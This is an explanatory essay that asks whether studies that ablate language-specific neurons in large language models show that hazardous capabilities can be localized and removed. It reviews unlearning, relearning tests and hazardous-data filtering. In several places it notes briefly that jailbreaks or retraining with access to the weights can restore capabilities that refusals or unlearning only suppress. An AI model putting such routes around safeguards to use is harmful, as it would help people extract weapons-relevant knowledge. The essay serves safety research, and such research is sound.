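# Whether localizing languages in neurons predicts that hazardous capabilities can be localized and removed

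## The argument from languages to dangerous capabilities

Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous collections of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This training gives a single model many abilities, such as writing French and Japanese, explaining chemistry and repairing computer code. Some of these abilities are hazardous, meaning that they could give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm, for example by developing a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers mostly respond by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers that block them. Both measures leave the knowledge in the network, and people can still extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around such defences. Deleting the part of the network on which a hazardous ability depends would be more thorough,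 if such a part exists.

Languages supply some encouraging evidence. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, singled out about 1% of the neurons in several models as specific to one or two languages. When they switched off the neurons belonging to one language, most of the damage fell on that language. A language is a big thing for a model to have learned. If it has something like an address in the network, perhaps expertise in weapons has one too. The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

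1. Breadth: a language is a broad capability, covering a large vocabulary, a grammar and countless uses.
2. Ablation: switching off a small set of neurons damages one language and leaves the others mostly intact.
3. Resemblance: a hazardous capability is like a language in the respects that made the damage so selective.
4. Conclusion: a hazardous capability also depends on a small set of parameters, and developers can find that set and remove the capability by deleting it.

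This argument has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the language results show only that breadth alone does not make a capability impossible to localize, since a deletion can affect something as broad as Spanish without affecting everything else in the network. This conclusion does not depend on the resemblance premise.

On the strong reading, success with languages makes success with hazards likely. This inference depends almost entirely on the premise that hazardous capabilities resemble languages. Surgeons can remove an appendix with little harm to the patient, which proves that some organs are dispensable, but it is poor evidence about the liver until someone shows that the liver is like the appendix. To resemble a language in the relevant way, a hazardous capability would plausibly need text of its own that developers can distinguish from other text, it would need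 to draw on features that other text seldom requires, and the model's useful abilities would have to work without it. A language meets all three conditions well, but it is much less clear whether a dangerous subject does.

The argument also has a gap, because evidence that ablation damages a capability does not show that ablation removes it.

### Neurons, ablation and why one measurement is not enough

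Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and it is here that Tang and colleagues looked for language neurons. It receives a list of numbers $h$ representing the token in its context, and in the standard design it computes

$$\text{output}(h)=\sum_j a_j\,w_j,\qquad a_j=f(h\cdot u_j).$$

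Each $j$ refers to one neuron. Its incoming weights $u_j$ determine which patterns in $h$ activate it, the function $f$ turns the strength of the match into an activation $a_j$, and its outgoing weights $w_j$ determine what it adds to the result. A neuron has a separate activation for every token. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 has about 2.29 million neurons.

Ablation means setting $a_j$ to zero for the chosen neurons, which removes their terms from the sum, and then measuring what the model can no longer do. Pruning makes the deletion permanent by zeroing the weights.

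Researchers need two datasets to choose the neurons and judge the result. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) used computer code as the forget set and general text as the retain set. They divided each feed-forward neuron's average absolute activation on code by its average absolute activation on general text, then pruned the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios. They then recalculated the scores and pruned again, because other neurons sometimes take over a task after the original ones are removed.

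Researchers usually measure forgetting by the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. (Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the loss.) A rise in loss on the forget set is weak evidence of selective removal, since deleting the entire network would also raise it. A claim of selective removal therefore also requires measuring how much the model loses on everything else, and comparing the two losses in performance. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Pochinkov and Schoots could cut accuracy on code by around 35% while reducing it by 5% on general text. When they cut accuracy on code by around 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Separability is thus a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on how much other performance the developer can give up.

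How cleanly a capability can be removed also depends on what is in the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to delete Python while keeping general programming ability than to separate code from ordinary text. The method was the same, and only the similarity between the target and the retained capability differed. This is a small result on older models, but it bears directly on the resemblance premise, since the capabilities closest to weapons biology are the rest of biology and medicine.

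Even the forget loss can overstate how much knowledge a deletion removed. After the deletion, the model may assign extremely low probabilities to a few relevant tokens, which raises the loss although the model keeps most of the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by training a small adjustment to the model's output probabilities before comparing losses.

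### How far a removal goes

Even if both measurements look good, the capability may still be there. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) poses this problem for a small network. Researchers train the network to stop reporting that an input has some attribute, and the corresponding output shrinks. The question is whether a slight change can restore recognition. Increasing the output again would not be enough, because the recovered detector must distinguish inputs that have the attribute from inputs that lack it.

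For language models it helps to separate three levels of success:

- Silence: the model stops showing the capability under ordinary prompts. Refusal training can achieve this.
- Inability: the model fails even when refusals are out of the way, for instance under a jailbreak or on a test that gives it nothing to refuse.
- Slow relearning: further training on the forget set brings the capability back no faster than it would teach a model that never had it.

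A capability is suppressed if anything stops it from showing, but strictly speaking it is removed only if the model is slow to relearn it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning (methods that change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge), describes a similar scale, from behavioural suppression through weakened internal representations to true forgetting. True forgetting would have to withstand attackers who have the model's weights, and the survey calls it an open challenge.

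Suppressing a capability in a model's outputs can fall far short of removing it from the weights, and one of the clearest demonstrations uses a language. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero, so its outputs showed no more ability in Korean than the oracle's. Yet when both models were trained further on Korean text, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model's original weights must therefore have kept a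 trace of Korean that no test of outputs would have found.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measures the same effect in chess models. Models that had never had a skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to learn it than models that had learned and then lost it. For a grammatical skill in models trained on web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, but there the removal methods had not reduced the skill to the never-trained level. Relearning speed therefore has to be judged against a model that never had the skill, because no absolute threshold shows that a skill has been removed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) test whether a capability is gone by retraining their models on roughly half a million tokens of forget data. They expect that training on many more tokens would partly produce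 the capability even in a model that had never seen the subject.

Tang and colleagues measured how well models predicted text and how good their written answers were with the language neurons turned off. Nobody trains a model to refuse Spanish, so a model that fails to answer in Spanish when asked is almost always unable to. But a model may withhold hazardous information it still has, because it has been trained to refuse. Neither measurement tests relearning, the level on this scale that matters most if an attacker can retrain the model.

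### Three things a developer might want to delete

A language is mainly a means of expression. The same fact about a virus can appear in Spanish or in English, and a model that loses its Spanish need not lose the fact. Tang and colleagues likewise posit language-specific regions for vocabulary, grammar and idiom, and language-agnostic regions for universal knowledge. If they are right, most dangerous knowledge lies outside the regions that the ablation premise describes. Consistent with this, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that unlearning should ideally hold up when someone tries a foreign language.

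A body of knowledge, such as virology, is a different target from a language. Much of it is dual-use. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Knowledge is also not quite the same as capability, which they define informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats this distinction as a fundamental challenge, because a harmful capability can emerge from combining pieces of knowledge that are beneficial on their own. In that case, there may be no forget set that contains the capability.

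A model that knows the relevant chemistry can decline to share it or share it with anyone who asks, so its readiness to give harmful answers is distinct from its knowledge. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning a distinct set of weights sharply reduces harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks, while largely preserving general abilities. This result localizes something much closer to the hazard than Spanish is. But a model that no longer produces harmful answers may still have the expertise behind them, and finding out would require a separate test of what it knows.

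### Spanish and Korean as stand-ins

Researchers do make the inference from harmless capabilities to harmful ones, and Pochinkov and Schoots come close to stating it outright. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill that carries limited risk in a research setting, and they expect their method to apply to harmful skills such as manipulation because it needs only a small dataset representing the target. This conclusion is a little hasty, because a method that can run on any dataset won't necessarily succeed on every one. Their own difficulty with Python suggests that the method will work better on some datasets than on others.

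Shilov and colleagues are more cautious. They eventually want to remove weapons-related knowledge, but they tested their method by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model and then biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They acknowledge that these are "proxy scenarios" and not genuine chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. They add that their models are too small for tests of dangerous capability to be meaningful.

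Languages are useful for such work because every document can be labeled correctly. Shilov and colleagues used Spanish text translated from English, so they knew the language of each document and could mislabel a chosen fraction to test the effect. Using a language this way, as a screening test, requires only the weak reading. A method that cannot remove Spanish under ideal conditions is unlikely to remove virology under bad ones, and a method that can is worth testing on something harder.

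Other groups have chosen proxies closer to hazardous capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses medical capability. Roland and colleagues began with topics in children's stories, then moved to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a proxy for specialized code, the programming language Lisp. They describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to production models.

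Lee and colleagues offer a rare comparison between removing a language and removing hazardous knowledge. Their method damages an unlearned model with noise and then retrains it on its own earlier outputs. It clearly beat other methods at removing Korean and at removing multiplication and division. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge, it still slowed relearning, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 4.9%, and other methods reached a similar balance of forgetting and retention. Lee and colleagues attribute this weaker result to too little retraining, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. They may be right, but the amount of retraining and the base model changed along with the target, so the comparison does not show how much of the lost advantage was due to the subject matter.

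Some researchers doubt the resemblance premise more directly. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) observes that some proponents simply assume that topics such as synthetic biology can be targeted for removal. It also notes that users can supply the missing information in the prompt. This seems a worse problem for hazards than for languages, because a few pasted pages might restore a missing laboratory protocol but would hardly restore a model's ability to use Spanish.

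Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, object that biological knowledge includes much of what a person would need to build a biological weapon. If a developer withholds only the weapons material, the model may know enough general biology to work out the rest, but withholding more may make it useless for biology. Strict unlearning aims to produce a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set. *Position* (2026) points out that if the forget set contributed to a useful ability, a properly unlearned model must lose that ability too. A method that preserves the ability may be very useful, but it isn't strict unlearning. Lee and colleagues use a looser definition, in which the forget and retain sets are only examples of what to remove and what to keep. Useful and hazardous knowledge overlap under either definition. Cloud and colleagues concede that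 removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and they claim only that their training method plausibly achieves a better tradeoff.

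## What happens when language neurons are switched off

Most of the evidence for the ablation premise comes from one method of choosing neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced. It requires only text in several languages and a count of how often each neuron fires on each language. It doesn't measure what a neuron contributes to the model's answers, and this omission matters a good deal.

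### How LAPE selects neurons

The calculation starts by running the model on text in one language at a time. A neuron counts as active on a token if its activation is above zero. For neuron $j$ and language $k$, the activation probability $p_j^k$ is the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron is active. A busy neuron may be active on most tokens in every language, so these probabilities need not add up to 1. Dividing each one by their sum gives a distribution over the $L$ languages, and LAPE is the entropy of that distribution:

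$$q_j^k=\frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{m=1}^{L}p_j^m},\qquad \text{LAPE}_j=-\sum_{k=1}^{L}q_j^k\ln q_j^k.$$

Entropy is low when most of a neuron's activity falls on one language and high when the activity is even across all of them. Take an invented neuron that is active on 90% of Spanish tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Japanese tokens. The three probabilities already add up to 1, so normalization leaves them alone, and the entropy is

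$$-(0.90\ln 0.90+0.05\ln 0.05+0.05\ln 0.05)\approx 0.39\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. A neuron that was equally active in all three languages would have the maximum score, $\ln 3\approx 1.10$. If the invented neuron also fired on 90% of English tokens, its score would rise to about 0.80.

Tang and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, but a neuron that rarely fires can have a low score. One that was active on 0.9% of Spanish tokens and 0.05% of tokens in each other language would also have a score of 0.39, because normalization removes the overall firing rate. They therefore required a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold was the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. A selected neuron belongs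 to every language in which it passes the threshold, so some belong to two or more.

The score also depends on which languages go into the comparison. A neuron that looks specific to Spanish when compared with English and Japanese might fire just as often on Portuguese. Anyone adapting the method to virology would also have to decide what to compare virology with.

### The damage to a language and to its neighbours

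Tang and colleagues recorded activations on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They worked mainly with three sizes of LLaMA-2, whose training data was about 90% English, and with BLOOM, whose training data had a much more even mix of languages but did not officially include Japanese. They then zeroed the neurons of one language at a time and measured perplexity on another million tokens per language. This text dated from after September 2022, to ensure that none of it was in either model's training data.

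Switching off a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language. The same happened in three other model families, Mistral, OPT and Phi-2. When neurons were chosen by their average activation instead of by how often they fired, switching off the Indonesian set also damaged Spanish.

In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the method selected about 23,000 neurons across all seven languages, or 1% of the model's total. Each language other than English had between 4,980 and 6,154 of them, so deleting one of these languages meant zeroing only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the model's neurons. The most impressive part of the result is that zeroing so few neurons can do so much damage.

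Perplexity does not measure the model's own writing, so Tang and colleagues translated a set of general questions, excluding mathematics and coding, into each language and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the ratings for the largest LLaMA-2. Its last column shows the lowest rating that resulted from switching off another language's neurons.

| Language of the answers | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Worst other set off |
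|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Switching off random neurons changed the ratings by less than 0.3 in either direction, so the damage from switching off language neurons was not just the effect of deleting a few thousand neurons. Each language's ratings fell most when its own neurons were switched off, but the harm was less selective than the perplexity results suggest. On average, a language lost 1.4 points when its own neurons were switched off and 0.6 points when another language's were. French was the extreme case, losing almost as much from the deletion of Spanish neurons as from the deletion of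 its own. By this measure, a developer who wanted to delete Spanish and keep French would have had little success.

Zeroing more neurons did not confine the damage to the target language. Tang and colleagues raised the share of neurons they treated as language-specific from zero to 10% and switched off the French ones. French perplexity rose, and so did Spanish perplexity, while other languages changed relatively little. We would expect this pattern if related languages rely on some of the same parts of the model.

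Languages look more separate under a different method. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, collected 500 texts in each of six languages and measured how well each neuron's average activation on a text predicted the text's language. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons whose activity best signalled its presence and the 1,000 that best signalled its absence. In XGLM, a multilingual model with 564 million parameters, any two languages shared between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 neurons, or less than 5%.

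This low overlap is partly a product of the method. A neuron that fires on both French and Spanish predicts French poorly, because the Spanish texts count as counterexamples, so neurons that serve related languages tend to drop out. French shared more neurons with Chinese (93) than with Spanish (57). *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), which used LAPE on 21 languages, found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons in Llama-3.1, about three quarters of each language's set. Short lists of neurons with little overlap are therefore weak evidence that a developer could delete one language without affecting related ones. The direct evidence is the damage measured when a language's neurons are switched off.

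### Where the neurons lie

In the largest LLaMA-2 model, which has 80 layers, language neurons cluster near the input and output. The second layer has about 7,000 of them and each of the last four has more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. Tang and colleagues compared this distribution with how the model represents sentences that have the same meaning in different languages. The representations became more similar over the early layers, then less similar towards the output. Tang and colleagues therefore proposed that the bottom layers convert each language into a shared form and the top layers convert the result back into the words of a particular language. Kojima and colleagues, who also found most of their neurons in the first and last few layers, interpret the middle layers as processing meaning independently of language.

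Newer models only partly fit this pattern. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a deliberately multilingual family. They found few language neurons in the early layers and strong peaks in the late ones, around layers 27 and 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1. Tang and colleagues' counts for BLOOM show the same late concentration, so the cluster near the output is much more consistent across models than the one near the input, which may be peculiar to LLaMA-2 and a few other older models.

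English has unusually few neurons of its own. It made up about 90% of LLaMA-2's training data, but only 836 neurons in the largest version are specific to it. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer specific neurons. An equally plausible explanation is that the parts of the model that handle English also handle everything else, so few look specific to English. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1, where they counted 61 neurons for English and 1,492 for Tibetan.

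The number of neurons specific to a language is therefore a poor guide to how well a model knows it, and the language a model has learned best may be the hardest to isolate. This is a problem for the argument that hazardous capabilities can be localized. A dangerous subject that relies on the same mechanisms as the rest of science would be more like English than Tibetan, and a search for neurons that fire on little else might find almost none.

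### What the neurons control

Researchers can also turn language neurons up to help show what they do. Kojima and colleagues fixed each chosen neuron at its median value for the target language and had the model generate text from an empty prompt 100 times. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it rose only from 15% to 36%.

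They also asked LLaMA-2 to translate a sentence about Machu Picchu without naming a target language. With no intervention, the model repeated the English sentence. It translated the sentence into German when they turned up its German neurons and into French when they turned up its French neurons. Both translations kept the three structures mentioned in the original. Turning up the neurons changed the output language but left the content largely the same.

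Tang and colleagues used the same idea to correct a common fault, answering in the wrong language. Raising Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text increased the share of Indonesian questions the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. GPT-4's rating of the content rose only slightly, from 4.16 to 4.28.

Control is less reliable when the intervention has to override the language of the question. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 six simple questions in 21 languages, switched off the neurons for the question's language and added activations typical of another language. The model answered in the intended language 42% of the time when they used the top 1% of neurons and 55% when they used the top 5%. It was harder to make the model answer in languages with little training data.

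All this suggests that many of these neurons help select the language of the output. They could do this without holding everything a model needs to use that language.

### How much of a language goes

When the Chinese neurons were switched off, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. The lowest possible rating is 1, so the answers kept a little under half of their original margin above the minimum. This first estimate suggests that the model kept much of its ability to answer in Chinese, although that ability was not very good to begin with.

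Tang and colleagues print the opening of one such answer. The prompt was to imagine being a climber on the summit of Mount Everest and describe the emotions and the view. With all its neurons on, the model replied in Simplified Chinese that it felt excited and proud. With the Chinese neurons off, it wrote mostly in Traditional characters, another way of writing the same language, but added a sentence in English and spelled parts of the mountain's Chinese name in Latin letters. It still answered as a climber on the summit and described its feelings.

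This looks more like a loss of output form than a loss of knowledge. The model still gave a relevant answer to the question, but it could no longer keep to one script or even one language. The location of the neurons also supports this interpretation. If most processing of meaning happens in the middle layers, then deleting neurons mainly in the outer layers should garble the words but spare much of the underlying meaning.

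Still, one answer can't settle this. Tang and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and nobody knows how typical it is. The question asks for imagined feelings and requires almost no facts, so a model that had lost much of its factual knowledge could have answered it just as well. The average ratings don't help either, because GPT-4 would presumably mark an answer down for mangled script, thin content or both, and the single score doesn't show which.

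In another, perhaps more telling example, they asked LLaMA-2 in Spanish how to improve time management, with its Spanish neurons switched off and its Chinese neurons turned up. The model gave sensible advice in nearly fluent Chinese, including making a daily plan and resisting distractions. It had evidently processed the Spanish question without the neurons that supposedly served Spanish. This too is a single case, and general advice about time management is easy to produce once a model has recognized the topic.

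Gurgurov and colleagues observed something similar on a larger scale when they put 70 English questions to Llama-3.1 and switched off the neurons of one major language after another. With English off, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off as well, it answered mostly in Russian, and switching off more languages shifted its answers towards Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Some answers were still in English, Spanish or French after those languages' neurons had been switched off. The model could still respond to English questions when it changed language, though Gurgurov and colleagues did not grade the quality of its answers.

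### Writing a language and understanding it

Tests that require reading but almost no writing can separate the two kinds of loss. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of this sort in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, although their aim was to find out whether language neurons could help a model that had learned a task in English to perform it in languages with less training data. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on two tasks in English, then tested them in other languages with the language neurons at various settings.

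On XNLI, a model reads two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. This requires the model to understand the language but not to write it. On XQuAD, a model reads a passage and must answer a question by reproducing the exact words from the passage. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with LAPE neurons set to zero.

| Test and language | Neurons on | Neurons off |
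|---|---|---|
| XNLI accuracy, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI accuracy, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| XNLI accuracy, Urdu | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD exact match, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 |
| XQuAD exact match, Hindi | 38 | 23 |
| XQuAD exact match, Chinese | 56 | 33 |

Zeroing the neurons clearly raised perplexity but hardly changed accuracy on XNLI. The model could still follow Hindi and Urdu well enough to recognize a contradiction. On XQuAD, however, exact matches fell by between a fifth and two fifths in Llama 3.1, and the Chinese score fell from 47 to 14 in Mistral Nemo. Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting activations to zero doesn't significantly degrade performance, but only the XNLI results support this.

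The contrast is roughly what we would expect if the model had become worse at writing the language, because copying an answer requires producing Hindi words, unlike choosing one of three labels. However, XQuAD is also the harder reading task, and under exact match a single wrong character makes an answer count as wrong. A more lenient score, which gives credit for overlapping words, fell from 77.5 to 63.2 for Chinese in Llama 3.1, and some loss of comprehension could account for part of that drop.

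Mondal and colleagues also question whether setting a neuron to zero switches it off. Activations can be negative, and negative values may carry information too, so zero isn't necessarily a neuron's resting state. When they instead set Llama 3.1's Vietnamese neurons to the 10th percentile of their usual values, XQuAD exact matches fell to 10, compared with 32 at zero. The lower setting did no more damage in Hindi, where the score stayed at 37. Still, how much of a language seems to depend on these neurons varies with the value the experimenter chooses. An extreme value may also disrupt other parts of the network, so a bigger drop in score doesn't necessarily mean that more of the language was removed.

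They also trained the neurons. Vietnamese accuracy on XNLI was 80.1% or 80.2% whether they tuned English neurons, Vietnamese neurons or both, and tuning random neurons gave similar results. If the Vietnamese neurons were a self-contained store of Vietnamese ability, tuning them might be expected to help more than tuning others. But the result is only weak evidence about what the neurons contain, because the training examples were in English and training the attention layers at the same time had probably already taught the model the task. Gurgurov and colleagues did obtain modest gains on several tasks by adding to the neurons' activations instead of overwriting them. Neither result suggests that one set of neurons holds a whole language.

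### Neurons that fire and neurons that matter

A neuron can be active on Vietnamese text without being necessary for Vietnamese. Le and Li (2026) make this objection to LAPE in *CRANE* and propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the output. Their method starts from the model's prediction and works backwards layer by layer, dividing the credit for the prediction among the neurons. They do this for many inputs in each language and look for neurons whose credit is concentrated in a few inputs in the target language but not in other languages. Then they zero those neurons and test what the model can no longer do.

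The comparison of the two methods used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Zeroing the LAPE neurons had almost no effect. The Chinese score fell from 34.7% to 34.1%, and the Vietnamese score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%. Zeroing random neurons did more harm, lowering the Chinese score to 31.7%. The model answers each question with a single letter, so removing neurons that mainly shape Chinese text has little effect on the score, while a random set will include some neurons with more general functions.

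Le and Li followed Tang and colleagues' procedure for open questions but did not find the large drops that Tang and colleagues had found in a model ten times the size. When Le and Li zeroed the language neurons identified by LAPE, the average rating of the base model's Chinese answers rose from 2.37 to 2.67. The base model started so near the bottom of the scale that its answers had little room to get worse, but the chat version started at 6.83 and fell only to 6.73. The two studies' results may differ because of model size or because the groups chose the neurons differently. Le and Li did not report perplexity, so it's hard to tell whether their deletion reproduced the damage from the original study at all.

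CRANE's own neurons have a much larger effect. Switching off the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3%. All three tests offer four options, so guessing yields about 25%, and Vietnamese lost its entire margin over that. English also fell from 45.8% to 35.2%, losing about half of its margin, and Chinese fell from 34.7% to 28.2%, losing about two thirds. Le and Li describe the damage as selective but not exclusive, which seems to understate the harm to the other two languages.

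The method also failed on Chinese. Zeroing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score only to 33.1%, a smaller drop than zeroing random neurons caused. On Le and Li's measure of selectivity, the Chinese set scored 0.078 and the random set 0.153. This contradicts their statement that CRANE consistently beat both alternatives. None of these figures deserves much weight alone, because they come from one model and three languages, with small margins over guessing. Together they suggest a trade-off between how specific neurons are to a language and how necessary they are for using it.

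Neurons may be the wrong unit to target. Many respond to several unrelated things, so deleting one removes more than the experimenter intended. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They adapted LAPE to these features and found that 540 of about two million in Llama 3.2 1B were specific to one language. Suppressing a language's features raised the model's perplexity on that language, with relatively little effect on others. This selectivity is promising, but LAPE neurons had also looked very selective when measured by perplexity.

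### Two missing tests

The studies above do not show whether facts survive the deletion of a language, which is the question that matters most for hazardous knowledge. None of them tested whether a model that could state facts in both Spanish and English could still state them in each language after its Spanish neurons were switched off.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested models on unfinished factual sentences, such as one about the country whose capital is Dublin. Amplifying another language's neurons made the model more likely to name the country in that language, and with the best settings this worked about 90% of the time. But the measure compares the correct answer in one language with the correct answer in another, never with a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the model knows the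 fact.

Rahmanisa and colleagues also tested their models' factual knowledge. Amplifying the neurons of the wrong language changed average accuracy by about one percentage point or less, while accuracy on a reasoning test fell by between 3 and 7 points. Factual knowledge therefore seems fairly robust to this sort of interference. But amplifying French neurons during a Turkish test differs from deleting the Turkish neurons, so the result is at most suggestive.

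A proper test would not be difficult to run. A researcher could select facts that a model reliably gives in both Spanish and English, zero the Spanish neurons, and ask about each fact in three ways: in English, in Spanish with a request to reply in English, and in Spanish with a reply in Spanish. If the model failed only when replying in Spanish, it would have lost the ability to express the facts in Spanish. If it also failed to answer Spanish questions in English, it would have lost some comprehension of Spanish. The test would indicate that the facts were gone too only if the model failed more of the English questions than it does after random deletions.

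The other missing test is relearning. In these experiments, no one retrained a model on a language after deleting that language's neurons to see how quickly the language returned. In most of them, the researchers deleted the neurons only temporarily, by holding their activations at zero while the model ran, and left the weights unchanged. Anyone with access to the weights could undo that without any training by letting the neurons fire again.

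Making the deletion permanent would close that route but leave more than 99% of the neurons in place, including those that apparently let the model go on reading the language. There is reason to expect the model to relearn the language quickly, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model did with Korean. Language ablation suppresses the language less thoroughly than their method did, since an ablated model can often still show that it knows the language without any retraining.

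## How a dangerous subject differs from a language in text

Tang and colleagues took their texts from Wikipedia, which publishes each language separately, so they hardly had to sort them by language. A developer looking for the neurons behind weapons-related virology has no comparable source. The relevant passages are scattered through papers, textbooks and web pages, mostly among harmless biology, and someone has to pick them out before searching for the neurons.

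### Sorting the text

Text isn't always easy to sort by language either. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight language-identification programs on web text in 109 language varieties that volunteers, mostly native speakers, had labelled by hand. They scored the programs by F1, which combines precision (the share of texts assigned to a language that are in it) with recall (the share of texts in that language that the program finds). The strongest program, GlotLID, averaged 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences in the 204 languages it covers, but only 68.6 on the web text, over 96 languages. No program averaged more than 79.3 on the web text in the languages it covers.

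The results are much better for widely supported languages. On 76 languages that seven of the programs have in common, with all the test sets combined, GlotLID scored 91.6 and had a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly assigned about one in a thousand texts from other languages to any given language. That rate is excellent for a common language. If a collection of a million documents contained 50,000 in Spanish, fewer than 1,000 others would be mislabeled as Spanish. But if only 100 were in some rare language, about 1,000 false positives would swamp them. *What Language is This?* (2026) warns of this problem in web data, where misclassified lines can outnumber correct ones. Closely related languages are also hard enough to tell apart that *OpenLID-v3* (2026) concentrates on improving precision for them.

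Most of these errors are failures of the software, since people largely agree on the right answer. When more than one volunteer labelled the same line for Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, the labels conflicted on only 3.2% of lines, and over half of those conflicts were between varieties of Arabic. The volunteers saw documents that software had already sorted by language, which probably reduced the number of conflicts, but it would be surprising if careful readers often disagreed about whether a page was in Spanish.

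In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep hazardous biology out of a model's training data. They started from scientific papers that the makers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark had collected as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, leaving 6,178. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the remaining terms.

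On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the keyword filter caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets, and the rest were harmless. In the main training data, it flagged 8.42% of 410 million documents, or about 35 million.

These figures are for a keyword list alone, which was meant to remove too much rather than too little. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to review the flagged documents. When they set it to remove only those it scored at 0.5 or higher, the share of training documents removed fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. Changing a filter's settings should not make a ninefold difference to how much Spanish it finds in a collection.

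The keyword list's precision on web data is probably lower than 44%, because precision falls as the target becomes rarer, and over a third of the test documents were targets, far more than on the web. O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model classify about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and it labeled only about 11% as targets. The model may have made mistakes, but this figure seems a better guide to the list's precision on ordinary training data. In this respect, a dangerous subject is much more like a very rare language than like Spanish.

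Low precision would blur the difference in activity that a search for neurons depends on. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in hazardous documents and 10% of tokens in other biology. If only 44% of the forget set is hazardous, the neuron will appear active on about 32% of the set's tokens. If 11% is hazardous, that falls to about 16%. Both figures are below the 0.515 threshold that Tang and colleagues used for their largest model, so the search would discard the neuron. Neurons for biology in general would look more important than they should, and a developer who deleted them would remove much of what the model uses to process harmless documents.

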